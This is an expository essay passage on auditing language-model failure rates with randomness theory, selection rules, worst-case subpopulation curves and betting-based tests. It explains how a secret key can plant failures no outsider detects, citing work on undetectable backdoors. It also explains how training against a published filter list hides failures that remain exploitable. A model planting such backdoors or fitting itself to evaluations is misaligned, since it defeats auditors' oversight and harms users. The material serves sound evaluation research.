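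They object to using all the computable rules because nobody knows what it would mean, ethically, for a group to be computable, or whether groups defined by gender are computable. Kamke's argument already rules out using every rule. They also insist that people choose the class of rules before looking at the data, because anyone who already has the sequence can easily put together a set of rules that it passes.

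This conclusion also holds for prompts, but for a somewhat different reason. Deciding which groups deserve fair treatment is a moral question, whereas the filters someone could apply to prompts are largely a matter of fact. They depend on what the person knows, how many trial queries they can make, and whether they have a copy of the model. We can't derive these facts mathematically, but two developers who disagree about the class can at least investigate them. The class also changes over time. Before Kim and colleagues published their results, hardly anyone would have thought to include a filter for the fraction 2/7.

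### The exploitability gap and the curve W(a)

Once someone has fixed a class of filters and a stream of ordinary traffic, they can measure how far the model falls short of the ideal. Let p be the overall failure rate and p(r) the failure rate among the queries that rule r takes. The exploitability gap is

(the highest value of p(r) for any rule r in the class) − p

If no rule attains a highest value, we use the least upper bound instead. For the fraction filter, the gap is the 29 percentage points found earlier. If the failures form a collective, the gap is zero. The converse holds if every filter keeps a share of the traffic strictly between 0 and 1 and the class also contains, for each filter, the one that keeps exactly what it drops. This is because the overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in the kept and dropped parts, so if one part is below the overall rate, the other must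 be above it.

The gap doesn't depend on how much traffic a filter keeps, so a filter that keeps one prompt in a million counts as much as one that keeps one in fifty. To account for size, let W(a) be the highest failure rate on any selection that keeps at least a fraction a of the traffic. Li and colleagues study this quantity for prediction models in general and call it worst-case subpopulation performance. They allow a selection to include a random portion of the prompts of a given kind, so it can match any fraction exactly.

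To find W(0.10) in the running example, take the worst 10,000 of the day's 100,000 prompts. All 2,000 fraction problems go in, with their 600 wrong answers. The other 8,000 have to come from the remaining prompts, where the failure rate is about 0.41%, and they add about 33 more. That makes 633 wrong answers in 10,000 prompts, or about 6.3%. For any a between 0.02 and 1, the same reasoning gives

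W(a) = (0.02 × 0.30 + (a − 0.02) × 0.0041) / a

| Share of traffic kept, a | W(a) with the fraction filter | W(a) if the filter could see the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.50 | 1.6% | 2% |
| 0.10 | 6.3% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 12.2% | 20% |
| 0.02 | 30% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 30% | 100% |

The last column gives the highest failure rate that any class of filters could reach. A filter that used the outcomes, as Kamke's inadmissible rule does, would select all 1,000 failures first and then add successes to fill its quota. Its failure rate would be p/a, which reaches 100% when a falls to 1%. The gap between the two columns depends on how much information the filters can use. If the model always fails on 600 particular fraction problems and somebody finds a way to recognise them, W(0.006) rises to 100%, while W(1) stays at 1%.

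People who manage investments have long used the same calculation. Conditional value-at-risk is the average loss in the worst share a of cases, for example on the worst 5% of trading days. Li and colleagues use a known theorem to show that W(a) is the conditional value-at-risk of the failure rate given what the filter can read. The theorem also replaces the search over all possible selections with a search for a single number, the threshold t that makes the following expression as small as possible:

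t + (1/a) × (average of the amount by which a prompt's failure rate exceeds t, counted as zero where it doesn't)

With a = 0.10, the best threshold is the ordinary prompts' rate of 0.0041. Only fraction problems, which are 2% of the traffic, have a higher rate, and the difference is 0.2959. The expression equals 0.0041 + 10 × 0.02 × 0.2959, or about 6.3% again.

One can also read the curve backwards, by setting the highest acceptable failure rate and finding the smallest share at which W stays within it. Li and colleagues call this share a certificate of robustness. In the example, if the acceptable rate of wrong answers is 5%, the share is about 13%, so every selection that makes up at least that much of the traffic is within the limit. Li and colleagues suggest basing a on the size of the smallest group one wants to protect. In the warfarin data, a was 5% when the aim was to protect patients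 aged 50 or over of every race.

That is a sensible way to protect ordinary users, who arrive in sizeable groups. It offers much less protection against an attacker, who can send the same rare kind of prompt repeatedly and has no reason to choose a filter that keeps 13% of the traffic. For an attacker, the left-hand end of the curve matters, where a is close to zero and the curve climbs towards the highest rate the filters can reach. The share still matters there, because a kind of prompt that makes up one in a million of the traffic is harder to find by chance than one that makes up one in fifty.

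### When the failure rate never settles

So far we have assumed von Mises' first condition, that the share of failures tends to a limit. Whether this condition holds depends on where the prompts come from.

The simplest case is a single prompt sent repeatedly with the same settings. If each reply is an independent draw with the same probability of failure, the share of failures tends to that probability. The second condition also holds, because the prompts are identical and past outcomes don't help predict the next one. With probability 1, the outcomes form a collective relative to any countable class of rules that use only the prompts and past outcomes. But the failure rate applies only to that prompt.

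In ordinary traffic, the mix of prompts changes over time. Suppose that fraction problems make up 10% of prompts during school terms and 2% in the holidays, and that terms and holidays each take up half the year and bring the same number of prompts. The rate of wrong answers is then about 3.4% in term time and 1% in the holidays. The running average still settles at about 2.2%, because each new year is a smaller share of the total. But the second condition fails, because a system that selects only term-time prompts gets wrong answers about 3.4% of the time. If the mix keeps drifting instead of repeating, the running average may have no limit.

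In *Towards a Strictly Frequentist Theory of Imprecise Probability*, Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023) argue that statisticians too readily assume that relative frequencies settle to a limit. They cite experiments in which measured frequencies kept fluctuating over very long periods. They also point out that no finite data set can refute the assumption, because the frequencies could still settle later.

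An adversary who controls the stream can make sure they never do. Suppose the running rate of wrong answers is 25%. The adversary sends prompts without fractions until the rate drops to 5%, then sends only fraction problems until it is back at 25%, and repeats this forever. Each swing must be long enough to offset the whole record before it. Getting down to 5% takes about 4.4 times as many queries as the adversary has sent so far, and getting back up takes 4 times as many as the new total, so a full cycle multiplies the length of the record by about 27. The running rate repeatedly passes through every value between 5% and 25% and never settles.

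Fröhlich and colleagues handle such sequences by keeping all the values that the running rate returns to, however long the sequence gets. These values are called limit points, and here they are all the numbers from 5% to 25%. The largest is the upper probability of a failure and the smallest is the lower probability. The running rate always has at least one limit point, so both probabilities always exist. When the rate settles, both equal von Mises' probability.

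*Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability* (2023), the longer version of their work, explains the upper probability in terms of losses. If an insurer pays a customer $1 for every wrong answer and charges a fixed premium of 15 cents per query, it will be ahead at some times and behind at others, and will keep falling behind by larger and larger sums. An upper probability of 0.25 means that 25 cents is the lowest premium that keeps the insurer's average loss from repeatedly returning to some amount above zero.

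The same work proves that, with any finite number of possible outcomes, for any closed curve of finite length there is a sequence whose frequencies go round it forever. If the outcomes are a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, someone who could choose them directly could move the three frequencies around any such loop. A prompter has less freedom, because they choose only the prompts and the model produces the outcomes. If the only choice in the running example is between fraction problems and the rest, no stream of prompts can keep the long-run rate of wrong answers above 30% or below 0.41%.

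The failure rate within each kind of prompt stays the same if the adversary draws that kind in the same way as ordinary users do, so the model still gets 30% of the fraction problems wrong and 0.41% of the others. Fröhlich and colleagues mention this possibility, in which frequencies converge under each selection rule but to different limits, as one way to develop their theory. They concede that without some such assumption, nothing about finite data follows from the theory, because the beginning of a sequence doesn't constrain its limit points. The assumption is natural for a model under attack. The adversary can then set the overall failure rate anywhere from 0.41% to 30%, so anyone who quotes an exploitability gap or a value of W(a) has to name the ordinary traffic they measured it against.

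## Failures that pass every listed rule and can still be predicted

Suppose a developer tests a model with a list of prompt filters and finds that 1% of the answers are wrong under each filter. The exploitability gap for that list is zero, but the wrong answers may still be predictable. Wald gave an example when he proved that collectives exist. He built one term by term from the list of rules, using a recipe so simple that anyone who knows it can predict every term.

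### Two filters and four counters

Take one filter that keeps long prompts and another that keeps English prompts. Together they divide the traffic into four cells. Let the model give a wrong answer to every hundredth prompt in each cell, and to no others. A day's traffic might then look like this:

| Cell | Prompts | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Long, English | 40,000 | 400 |
| Long, other languages | 10,000 | 100 |
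| Short, English | 30,000 | 300 |
| Short, other languages | 20,000 | 200 |

The filter for long prompts keeps 50,000 prompts, of which the model answers 500 wrongly. The filter for English keeps 70,000, of which it answers 700 wrongly. Both failure rates are exactly 1%. Combining the two filters doesn't raise the rate either, because it is also 1% for every combination of length and language.

But a person who counts the prompts in each cell knows that the model will fail on the 100th, 200th and 300th long English prompts. The rule "take a prompt if it brings its cell's count to a multiple of 100" selects 1,000 prompts a day, and the model gets all of them wrong. This rule is admissible because it uses only the prompts received so far and is applied before the model replies. The exploitability gap is zero with the two filters alone and 99 percentage points when the counting rule is added.

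Bienvenu and Shen describe Wald's construction for n rules and a limiting frequency of 1/2. Before each term, we can work out which of the n rules would select it, even if the rules depend on earlier outcomes, because those outcomes already exist. The n yes-or-no answers put the term into one of 2ⁿ cells. Within each cell, the terms alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Each rule selects the terms in half the cells, and mixing sequences with limiting frequency 1/2 gives a sequence with the same limiting frequency. To get a failure rate of 1%, we replace the alternating pattern with a repeating block of ninety-nine 0s followed by a 1.

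Ten filters make 1,024 cells and twenty make over a million, so a day's 100,000 prompts would leave most of the million cells empty. The failure rate would start well below 1%, because no cell produces a wrong answer until its hundredth prompt. However, each cell is always less than one wrong answer short of its 1%, so the total shortfall stays below 2ⁿ wrong answers for n filters and becomes negligible relative to the traffic as it grows. To handle an endless list of rules, Wald introduced them one at a time, each late enough that the shortfall could no longer change the limiting frequency.

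The developer can add the counting rule to the list, and the pattern above then fails the test. But three rules divide the prompts into eight cells, and the same recipe produces a new pattern in which the model fails on every hundredth prompt in each cell. The old counting rule now selects prompts with a failure rate of 1%, while a person with eight counters can predict every failure. Adding that person's rule makes sixteen cells, and the recipe can be repeated. No finite list of computable rules excludes every predictable pattern, because the recipe turns any such list into a pattern that passes the test and that a program can predict.

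Von Mises knew of sequences like these and refused to call them random. Arthur Copeland, Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper had each proposed allowing only rules that select a term when the few terms before it match a given string. According to Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen's *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (2009), von Mises found this unsatisfactory because an algorithm can easily construct sequences that pass. By his standard, a developer who checks a model's failures only against a fixed list of filters hasn't tested whether they are random.

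### A model without memory

No ordinary model keeps such counters, because it has no record of how many long English prompts other people have sent. But failures can be predictable without counting if a secret key determines which prompts cause them.

A keyed pseudorandom function takes a key k, for instance 256 random bits, and a text u, and returns a number F_k(u), for instance between 0 and 2¹²⁸ − 1. Anyone who has the key can compute this number quickly. A sealed box could contain either F_k, with a key drawn at random, or a table that gives every possible text its own truly random number. A program may submit texts of its choice, read the numbers returned, and then guess which one the box contains. The function is pseudorandom if no efficient program guesses right with a probability more than negligibly above 1/2. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial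 in the length of the key, and "negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in that length.

Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but cryptographers have proved that they exist if one-way functions do. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography already assumes they exist. An outright proof would also show that P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in computing. In practice, engineers rely on standard designs that have withstood many years of attacks.

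Now let the model give a wrong answer exactly when F_k(u) falls in the lowest 1% of its range. Suppose that some efficient filter could study earlier prompts and outcomes and then select fresh prompts, meaning ones that nobody has sent before, with a failure rate of 3%. We could use this filter to find out what is in the sealed box:

1. Submit each prompt to the box, and record a failure if the number is in the lowest 1% of the range.
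2. Let the filter go on until it has selected 10,000 fresh prompts, and count the failures among them.
3. If the box holds the random table, the number for a fresh prompt has no connection with anything the filter has used, so about 100 of the 10,000 fail, and almost never more than 150.
4. If the box holds F_k, about 300 fail.

We could therefore tell from the count which function was in the box, but we assumed that no efficient program can do that. The same argument rules out any gain that isn't negligible, although a smaller gain takes more prompts to detect. Without the key, no efficient filter can select fresh prompts that fail noticeably more often than 1% of the time. The prompts must be fresh because anyone who finds a failing prompt can send it again.

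The key-holder can compute F_k(u) for every prompt and so knows in advance which prompts the model will answer wrongly. They can also make the model fail on a question of their choice. They reword the question in trivial ways and compute F_k(u) for each wording until one value falls in the lowest 1%, which takes about 100 wordings on average. They do this on their own computer and send the model only the wording that fails.

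The key-holder's filter is a short, fast program with the key written into it. If the rule class is "all efficient programs", it contains this filter, so the wrong answers aren't a collective relative to that class. The cryptographic guarantee covers only programs that someone writes without knowing the key. An outsider knows that one of 2²⁵⁶ programs of this form predicts every failure but has no practical way to find it. Church's remark about gambling systems that merely exist applies here even to systems that are computable.

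Trained models can also have hidden failures of this type. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a classifier can plant failures in it that no efficient observer can detect without the key.

### Short descriptions of sequences that pass every computable rule

If the list contains every computable rule, no program can predict the sequence. The sequence can still have a lot of pattern. Mathematicians measure pattern with Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a string. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a very low complexity because a one-line program prints them, while a million tosses of a fair coin almost always have a complexity close to a million bits.

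Bienvenu, Hölzl and colleagues (2009), in *Separations of non-monotonic randomness notions*, set out a theorem that James Lathrop and Jack Lutz proved, as did Andrei Muchnik. Choose any computable function h(n) that never decreases and eventually exceeds every bound, however slowly it grows. Then there is a sequence that passes every computable rule, with limiting frequency 1/2, and whose first n terms have a description of at most h(n) bits plus a constant, for someone who already knows n. If h(n) is log₂ log₂ n, rounded up, the first billion terms need about five bits plus the constant. (The theorem covers gamblers who vary their stakes as well, so it applies to selection rules as a special case.)

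The proof resembles Wald's. It brings in programs one by one from a list of all programs. At each place, it chooses the term that doesn't increase the combined capital of the gamblers brought in so far. A computer could carry out the construction if it knew which programs are genuine rules that always reach a decision. No general method can determine this, so the construction needs one bit of advice per program. If it brings in new programs slowly enough, a handful of these bits is enough for billions of terms.

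Like the key in the earlier example, the advice is a few bits that let someone predict everything when they could otherwise predict nothing. In practice, the two differ in how long prediction takes. Vitányi points out in *Randomness* that sequences of this sort have very high complexity if the program has to print them within a limited time. Someone given the short description might therefore wait impossibly long for the next term, whereas F_k takes a fraction of a second.

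Larger rule classes force the description to be longer:

| Rule class, for limiting frequency 1/2 | Possible complexity of the first n terms |
|---|---|
| Computable rules, terms in order | As low as h(n) plus a constant, given n |
| The same, but programs may run forever on some inputs | As low as h(n) × log n, but not within a fixed multiple of log n |
| Computable rules, terms in any order | Close to n: the saving must be a vanishing share of n |

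The last row concerns the Kolmogorov–Loveland rules, which let a player turn the cards in any order. Kolmogorov asserted in the 1960s that a sequence could pass these rules even if its first n terms had a complexity of only about log n. Muchnik, Semenov and Uspensky (1998), in *Mathematical metaphysics of randomness*, refuted this and found the exact limit. For a computable D, a sequence that passes can have a complexity at least D(n) bits below n for all large n only if D(n)/n tends to zero. Merkle, Miller and colleagues (2005), in *Kolmogorov-Loveland Randomness and Stochasticity*, proved the stronger result that a sequence that passes can't have infinitely many beginnings that compress to 99% of their length, or to any other fixed fraction below 1.

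A prompter can try prompts in any order, so these rules are more relevant to a model, and passing all of them would be a much stronger result than passing the in-order ones. The figures in the table don't carry over directly to a failure rate of 1%. Even perfectly random outcomes with that rate compress to about 0.081 bits per prompt, by a formula that Vitányi gives, or about 8,100 bits for a day's 100,000 prompts, because nearly all the outcomes are 0s. A developer who finds that a log of outcomes shrinks by 92% can therefore conclude only that failures are rare.

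A gambler who can choose the order of the bets can use one computable strategy to beat every sequence that a program can print. Muchnik and colleagues construct this strategy for a gambler who bets at fair-coin odds and may vary the stake. The gambler sets aside a block of k places and a stake of 2⁻ᵏ for the kth program. Once that program has printed its terms for the block, the gambler bets the stake on them, and it doubles with each correct term, reaching 1 after k of them. Infinitely many programs print any given computable sequence, so the stake reaches 1 in infinitely many blocks, while the stakes lost on all the other blocks add up to at most 1. The gambler needs to choose the order because some programs never finish, and waiting for one of them would hold up every later bet.

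This one strategy would take far too long to run, so adding it to a developer's list would not solve the problem of Wald's counters in practice. The number of programs doubles with every extra bit of length, so a typical program containing a 256-bit key comes after roughly 2²⁵⁶ others.

Strategies that can bet on terms in any order also miss some patterns. *Separating Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness* (Liu and Meng, November 2026) settled a question open since the 1990s by constructing sequences that obey hidden equations but that no computable strategy beats, in any order and with any stakes. The simplest such equation requires three particular terms to have an even sum. Each term is a fair coin toss, even to somebody who has seen one of the others, but any two determine the third. A gambler who knows which three terms belong together can look at two and bet everything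 on the third, but one who doesn't know will usually have looked at all three before noticing. Liu and Meng place systems of such equations in infinitely many blocks, so that each strategy wins only a limited amount from them.

Their sequences still fail a statistical test, because a test can be run after the event, when it no longer matters which card came last. A log of a model's failures might likewise contain a real pattern that a statistician could demonstrate afterwards but no attacker could have used. But an attacker who somehow got hold of the equations could predict many terms, because a description d bits long fixes more than 2d terms of its block once the others are known.

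### Failures that nobody arranged

Wald's counters and the keyed function are both deliberate constructions, and a developer may reply that nobody arranged an ordinary model's errors to come out evenly under a list of filters. On this view, if the errors had a predictable pattern, at least one of hundreds of varied filters should show a raised rate, because it would be a strange coincidence for the pattern to balance out across all of them.

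This is a good argument provided that nobody used the list to train or choose the model, nobody who controlled the training had a reason to hide failures, and the list contains something close to whatever causes the errors. The third condition is the hardest to check. For example, filters for length, language and topic can hardly distinguish between versions of Kim and colleagues' juggler problem, so they would miss gpt-oss-20b's trouble with 2/7, even though nobody designed the model to pass them.

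Statisticians have found no significant departure from randomness in the digits of π, although, as Vitányi notes, a short program computes them all. According to Bienvenu and Shen, von Mises remarked in 1919 that the fifth decimal places in a table of the logarithms of 1 to 10,000 look roughly like a collective. The pattern becomes visible for numbers around one million, where the logarithm grows so slowly that the same fifth digit appears about 23 times in a row. These digits pass simple tests without being designed to, because the calculation behind them has nothing to do with the features that simple tests measure.

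A model run with fixed settings and no random draws is also a calculation, and its weights (the numbers it learned in training) act as the key, since anyone who has them can run a copy. The analogy is weaker for someone without the weights. Cryptographers designed keyed functions so that outsiders would learn nothing from examples, and have spent decades trying to break them. Nobody designed a model's errors that way, so an outsider may well find a pattern that the listed rules missed.

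### Training against a published list

The argument from accident no longer holds once a developer trains the model on the list. In the earlier example, the model gets 30% of fraction problems wrong. A published filter might pick out fractions written in figures, such as 2/7, which appear in 1,500 of the 2,000 fraction problems a day. The other 500 have the fraction in words, such as "two sevenths". The developer could then train the model on fractions in figures until it gets them wrong no more often than ordinary prompts.

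| | Prompts per day | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions in figures | 1,500 | 450 | 6 |
| Fractions in words | 500 | 150 | 150 |
| All other prompts | 98,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 556 |

After the model's improvement, ordinary users get little more than half as many wrong answers. The failure rate on the published filter has dropped from 30% to 0.4%, compared with about 0.56% on the rest of the traffic, so nothing on the list is worth exploiting any more. But someone who writes fractions in words still gets a failure rate of 30%, which used to be 30 times the average and is now 54 times. The published list even helps an attacker by showing which prompts are no longer worth trying.

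Training might instead have taught the model to handle fractions in general, and then the problems in words would have improved too. The rate on the published filter would be 0.4% either way. The worse case can occur without the developer intending any deception. In their proof, Bienvenu, Hölzl and colleagues choose each new term only to stop the listed gamblers from gaining, which produces a sequence that other gamblers can predict. Training against a list is looser, but it also rewards lower failure rates only where the list measures them.

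An evaluator can reduce this problem by keeping some filters secret until the developer has finished training, so that the developer cannot fit the model to them. Derr and Williamson's advice to choose the rules before looking at the data addresses a different risk, that the evaluator will fit the rules to the model. Secrecy does not help when a keyed function determines the failures, because no efficient filter written without the key would find them, whether or not the developer had seen it.

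A published list of randomness tests has already missed a similar problem. Randomised smoothing runs a classifier on many copies of an input with random noise added, to certify that small changes to the input won't alter the classifier's answer. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2024), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, showed that a compromised source of noise could make these certificates misstate a model's robustness by a factor of up to 81. The tests that the US standards agency NIST suggests for random number generators didn't detect the compromise.

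## Varying the stakes: Ville's objection and tests by betting

So far, the gambler has only decided when to bet. In 1939, the French mathematician Jean Ville let the gambler also decide how much to stake, and used this to show that von Mises' randomness condition allows sequences no fair coin would produce. Auditors can use the same idea to test a model while choosing each prompt based on earlier replies.

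### A sequence in which the 1s never lead

Ville proved that for any countable list of selection rules, there is a sequence in which 1s have limiting frequency 1/2, both overall and in every infinite subsequence that a rule on the list selects, but no initial segment contains more 1s than 0s. Bienvenu and Shen point out that Wald's construction already gives such sequences, because it mixes copies of 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and 1s never outnumber 0s at any point in a copy.

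With a fair coin, the chance that the 1s never lead is about 8% over 100 tosses, 0.8% over 10,000 and 0.08% over a million, and it keeps shrinking towards 0. The law of the iterated logarithm says what happens instead. With probability 1, the lead of the 0s over the 1s after n tosses keeps coming close to

√(2n × ln ln n)

and keeps falling to about the same distance below zero. Around the millionth toss, that distance is about 2,300. In Ville's sequence, the lead never falls below zero.

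A gambler who starts with $1 and bets at even odds can get rich from this. If the lead of the 0s eventually stays above any given number, betting $1 on 0 every time is enough. The gambler's capital is then $1 plus the lead, so the gambler never goes into debt. Otherwise, the lead keeps returning to some number d and, after some place T, never falls below it. Whenever the lead is d after T, the next term must be 0, and the gambler can safely stake everything on 0. The gambler doesn't know d, T or which case applies, but can divide the dollar among all these strategies, giving 50 cents to one, 25 cents to the next and so on. One of the shares grows without limit, and the others can lose only what the gambler put into them.

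Von Mises' condition doesn't exclude these winnings because it only limits the winnings per bet. Bienvenu and Shen restate it as a game in which a player bets $1 on each selected term, may borrow without limit, and wins only if the capital divided by the number of bets doesn't tend to zero. Someone who is $1,000 ahead after a million bets and $2,000 ahead after a hundred million is getting richer, but their winnings per bet tend to zero. With Church's computable rules, only such slow winnings are left in Ville's sequence. These rules include "after place T, take the next term whenever the lead is d", and if the lead kept returning to its lowest value, one of them would select only 0s.

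Fréchet presented Ville's result at the Geneva conference of 1937. According to Bienvenu and colleagues, Wald protested that people who had criticised the theory for excluding too many sequences were now complaining that it excluded too few. Von Mises accepted the theorem but saw no reason to change his definition. Following van Lambalgen, Zaffora Blando (2015) argues in *From von Mises’ Impossibility of a Gambling System to Probabilistic Martingales* that von Mises wanted a basis for probability as frequency and never set out to define unpredictability as such. That is a good defence of von Mises, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a model's failures are predictable.

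### Martingales

Ville described a betting strategy by the capital it produces. Let m(x) be the gambler's capital after a string of outcomes x, and write x0 and x1 for that string followed by a 0 or a 1. At even odds, the gambler gains as much from a correct guess as they lose from a wrong one, so

m(x) = (m(x0) + m(x1)) / 2

For example, a gambler with $8 who bets $3 on a 1 will have $11 or $5, which average $8. Ville called a function with this property a martingale. He was mainly interested in martingales that start at 1 and never go below zero, which means the gambler never stakes more than they have. A martingale wins against a sequence if its capital eventually exceeds every bound.

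For each selection rule, there is a martingale that wins against every sequence whose limiting frequency the rule changes. Suppose that 60% of the terms a rule picks are 1s. A gambler who stakes a fifth of their capital on a 1 at each of those terms multiplies it by 1.2 or by 0.8. The logarithm of the capital grows on average by

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per bet, which turns $1 into more than $500 million after 1,000 selected terms. A gambler who doesn't know whether there are too many 1s or too few, or by how much, can again divide the dollar among several versions of the strategy.

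Ville also proved that for any set of sequences with total probability 0, a single martingale wins against all of them. In the finite version, if a pattern has probability ε, some betting strategy multiplies the gambler's capital by 1/ε whenever the pattern appears. For example, the 1s have a 0.8% chance of never leading in 10,000 tosses, so a gambler can bet in a way that multiplies their capital by about 125 if that happens.

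### Stakes for someone choosing prompts

An attacker who only wants as many wrong answers as possible has little use for Ville's slow winnings, because they add almost nothing to the failure rate. The stakes matter when some failures are worth more than others. Suppose a shop's chatbot handles 1,000 requests for refunds that it should refuse, 990 of them for $10 and ten for $1,000, and wrongly grants ten. The failure rate is 1% whichever ten it grants, but the shop could lose anywhere from $100 to $10,000.

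If the chatbot's failures are a collective relative to a class of rules that can read the amount, the shop is fairly safe. The failure rate is then 1% at both $10 and $1,000, so in the long run the shop loses 1% of the money requested. The argument works for any fixed, finite set of amounts. It fails if customers can keep raising the amount, because a single request may then be larger than all the earlier ones combined. Even with a fixed maximum, the argument covers only the long run, and the shop could still lose a million dollars on its third request.

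### Ville's inequality

An auditor can run only a finite number of prompts, so results about limits are no use. But Ville also proved a result that applies to any finite number of bets. If a gambler starts with $1, bets at fair odds and never goes into debt, the chance that the capital ever reaches C dollars is at most 1/C.

To see why, let the gambler stop betting as soon as the capital reaches C. Every bet is fair, so the average capital after N rounds is still $1. If q is the chance of having reached C by then, those cases alone contribute at least q × C to the average. So q × C is at most 1, and q is at most 1/C, however large N is.

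The bound also holds if the odds are worse than fair, since the average capital can only fall then. If somebody multiplies their money by 20, either the odds were better than fair or something happened that had at most a 5% chance.

An auditor can use this to test a claim about a model, a method statisticians call testing by betting. The auditor's capital is an example of an e-value, a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the claim under test is true. *Game Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime Valid Inference SAVI* explains the idea as buying a quantity at its expected value and then seeing what it turns out to be worth.

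### Betting against a 1% failure rate

Suppose a developer claims that whatever prompt an auditor chooses, the probability of a wrong answer is at most 1%. This claim is too easy to refute if it covers single prompts, because when a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, the auditor can find one wrong answer and keep sending that prompt. The claim should instead cover kinds of prompt. The auditor names a kind, and a program draws a prompt from it at random. If the overall rate of wrong answers is 1%, the claim then means that the exploitability gap is zero.

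At fair odds for a 1% event, a $1 stake returns $100 if the model answers wrongly. The condition on the auditor's capital becomes

m(x) = 0.01 × m(x1) + 0.99 × m(x0)

Say the auditor suspects that the model gets 5% of some kind of prompt wrong. The best plan is to stake about 4% of the capital on each prompt. A wrong answer then multiplies the capital by 5, which is 5% divided by 1%, and a right answer multiplies it by about 0.96, which is 95% divided by 99%. After 73 prompts, $1 has become:

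| Wrong answers in 73 prompts | Auditor's capital |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0.05 |
| 1 | $0.26 |
| 2 | $1.34 |
| 3 | $6.97 |
| 4 | $36 |

If the auditor is right about the 5%, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by

0.05 × ln 5 + 0.95 × ln 0.96 ≈ 0.041

per prompt. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, give the approximate number of draws needed as the logarithm of the target divided by this growth rate. For a target of 20, that is ln 20 / 0.041, or about 73 prompts.

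For the fraction problems, which the model gets wrong 30% of the time, the auditor should bet more boldly. A wrong answer then multiplies the capital by 30 and a right one by about 0.71. The growth rate is about 0.78, and the formula gives about 4 prompts. The earlier estimate and this one are both a little low, because the capital grows in jumps and usually overshoots the target. The true averages are nearer 90 and 5 prompts, respectively.

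Overshooting also makes the test stricter than necessary. If every kind has a failure rate of exactly 1%, the auditor who bets on 5% has about a 3% chance of ever reaching $20, below the 5% that Ville's inequality allows. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how an auditor who fixes a maximum number of prompts in advance can use a lower target with the same protection against false alarms.

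### Choosing prompts along the way

The auditor may choose each kind of prompt after seeing all the earlier results. If the developer's claim is true, the next bet is at fair odds or worse for every kind the auditor could choose, so the auditor's capital can't rise on average. The auditor may also stop at any time, or continue past a planned stopping point.

The usual tests, designed for a batch of fixed size, raise far too many false alarms if an auditor repeats them after every reply and stops at the first significant result. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a standard test on a rolling window raised an alarm in 75% of the runs on one dataset and 67% on another, although nothing had changed in any of those runs. A betting test on the same data kept false alarms within the intended limit.

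An auditor who doesn't know how often the model fails can split the capital between strategies. Used alone, the strategy for a 30% failure rate steadily loses money on a kind of prompt that the model fails 5% of the time. If the auditor instead puts 50 cents into each of the two strategies above, the total is at least half of what the better one would have earned from a whole dollar, so that strategy has to multiply its money by 40 instead of 20. By the same formula, this takes only about 89 prompts instead of 73 on the 5% kind, and about 5 instead of 4 on the 30% kind.

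The same trick works when the auditor doesn't know when to start betting. An auditor may need a few dozen prompts to find out where a model is weak, so some of the tests in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) spread the auditor's money over every possible starting point.

### Audits of real models

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues audited a system that uses a language model to extract information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, and the system agreed with the experts 88% of the time. The audit tested the claim that the system's accuracy was at least 83% on every group that made up 5% or more of the cases. Accuracy was below 83% in 11 of the 28 categories, and the lowest was 58%.

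The automated auditor had no information about the categories. After each result, it retrained a set of small neural networks to predict from the text where the system would go wrong, and used the predictions to choose the next case. It came to concentrate on the categories where accuracy was low (the rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor chose it was −0.84). In a separate experiment with simulated errors on graduate-level science questions, an auditor given the weak spot at the start could refute the claim in as few as 15 to 25 questions.

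Other researchers have used betting to detect changes in a model. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) removed the safety training from three small models and bet that a neural network could tell the altered versions' toxicity scores from the originals'. With a target of $20 and up to 2,000 samples, they detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 nearly 80% of the time. When only the random draws differed, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

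Choosing the prompts has a drawback when the aim is to measure a model's average accuracy. An evaluator who asks some questions less often has to give the results from those questions more weight to keep the average unbiased. A question with a tenth of the usual chance of being asked counts ten times as much, so one surprising answer could bankrupt the evaluator unless every bet is small. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) found that choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes beat cleverer methods for this reason.

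Zhou, Xie and Liu studied the same problem for a developer who wants to know whether an update has improved a model. A second model judges the answers, and people check some of its verdicts. A standard method rarely checks verdicts the judge is confident about. In one simulation with 3,000 prompts, raising the judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 99.9% increased the number of human labels this method needed from 1,426 to 2,743. Their method also checks confident verdicts, in proportion to how badly wrong they could be, and needed 518 labels with the better judge.

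All these guarantees assume that the bets are at fair odds or worse when the claim is true. Suppose a model never answers wrongly, but an automatic judge marks 5% of its answers as wrong. The auditor's capital will then grow exactly as it does on a kind of prompt with 5% wrong answers, and the model will fail the audit. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports a similar case, in which detectors based on e-values ran on real streams of forecasts that didn't satisfy the detectors' assumptions. They raised an alarm in all 135 runs, at every threshold tested. The paper recommends also running the test on clean data and reporting how often it raises an alarm there.

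### When the auditor wins nothing

An auditor who reaches $20 has good evidence against the developer's claim, but losing everything is not comparably good evidence for it. Suppose the auditor of the model that gets 30% of fraction problems wrong never thinks of fractions, and draws 100 prompts from all the ordinary traffic. Typically, one answer will be wrong. With the stakes for a 5% failure rate, that leaves about 8 cents of the original dollar, the same as if the model had no weak spot.

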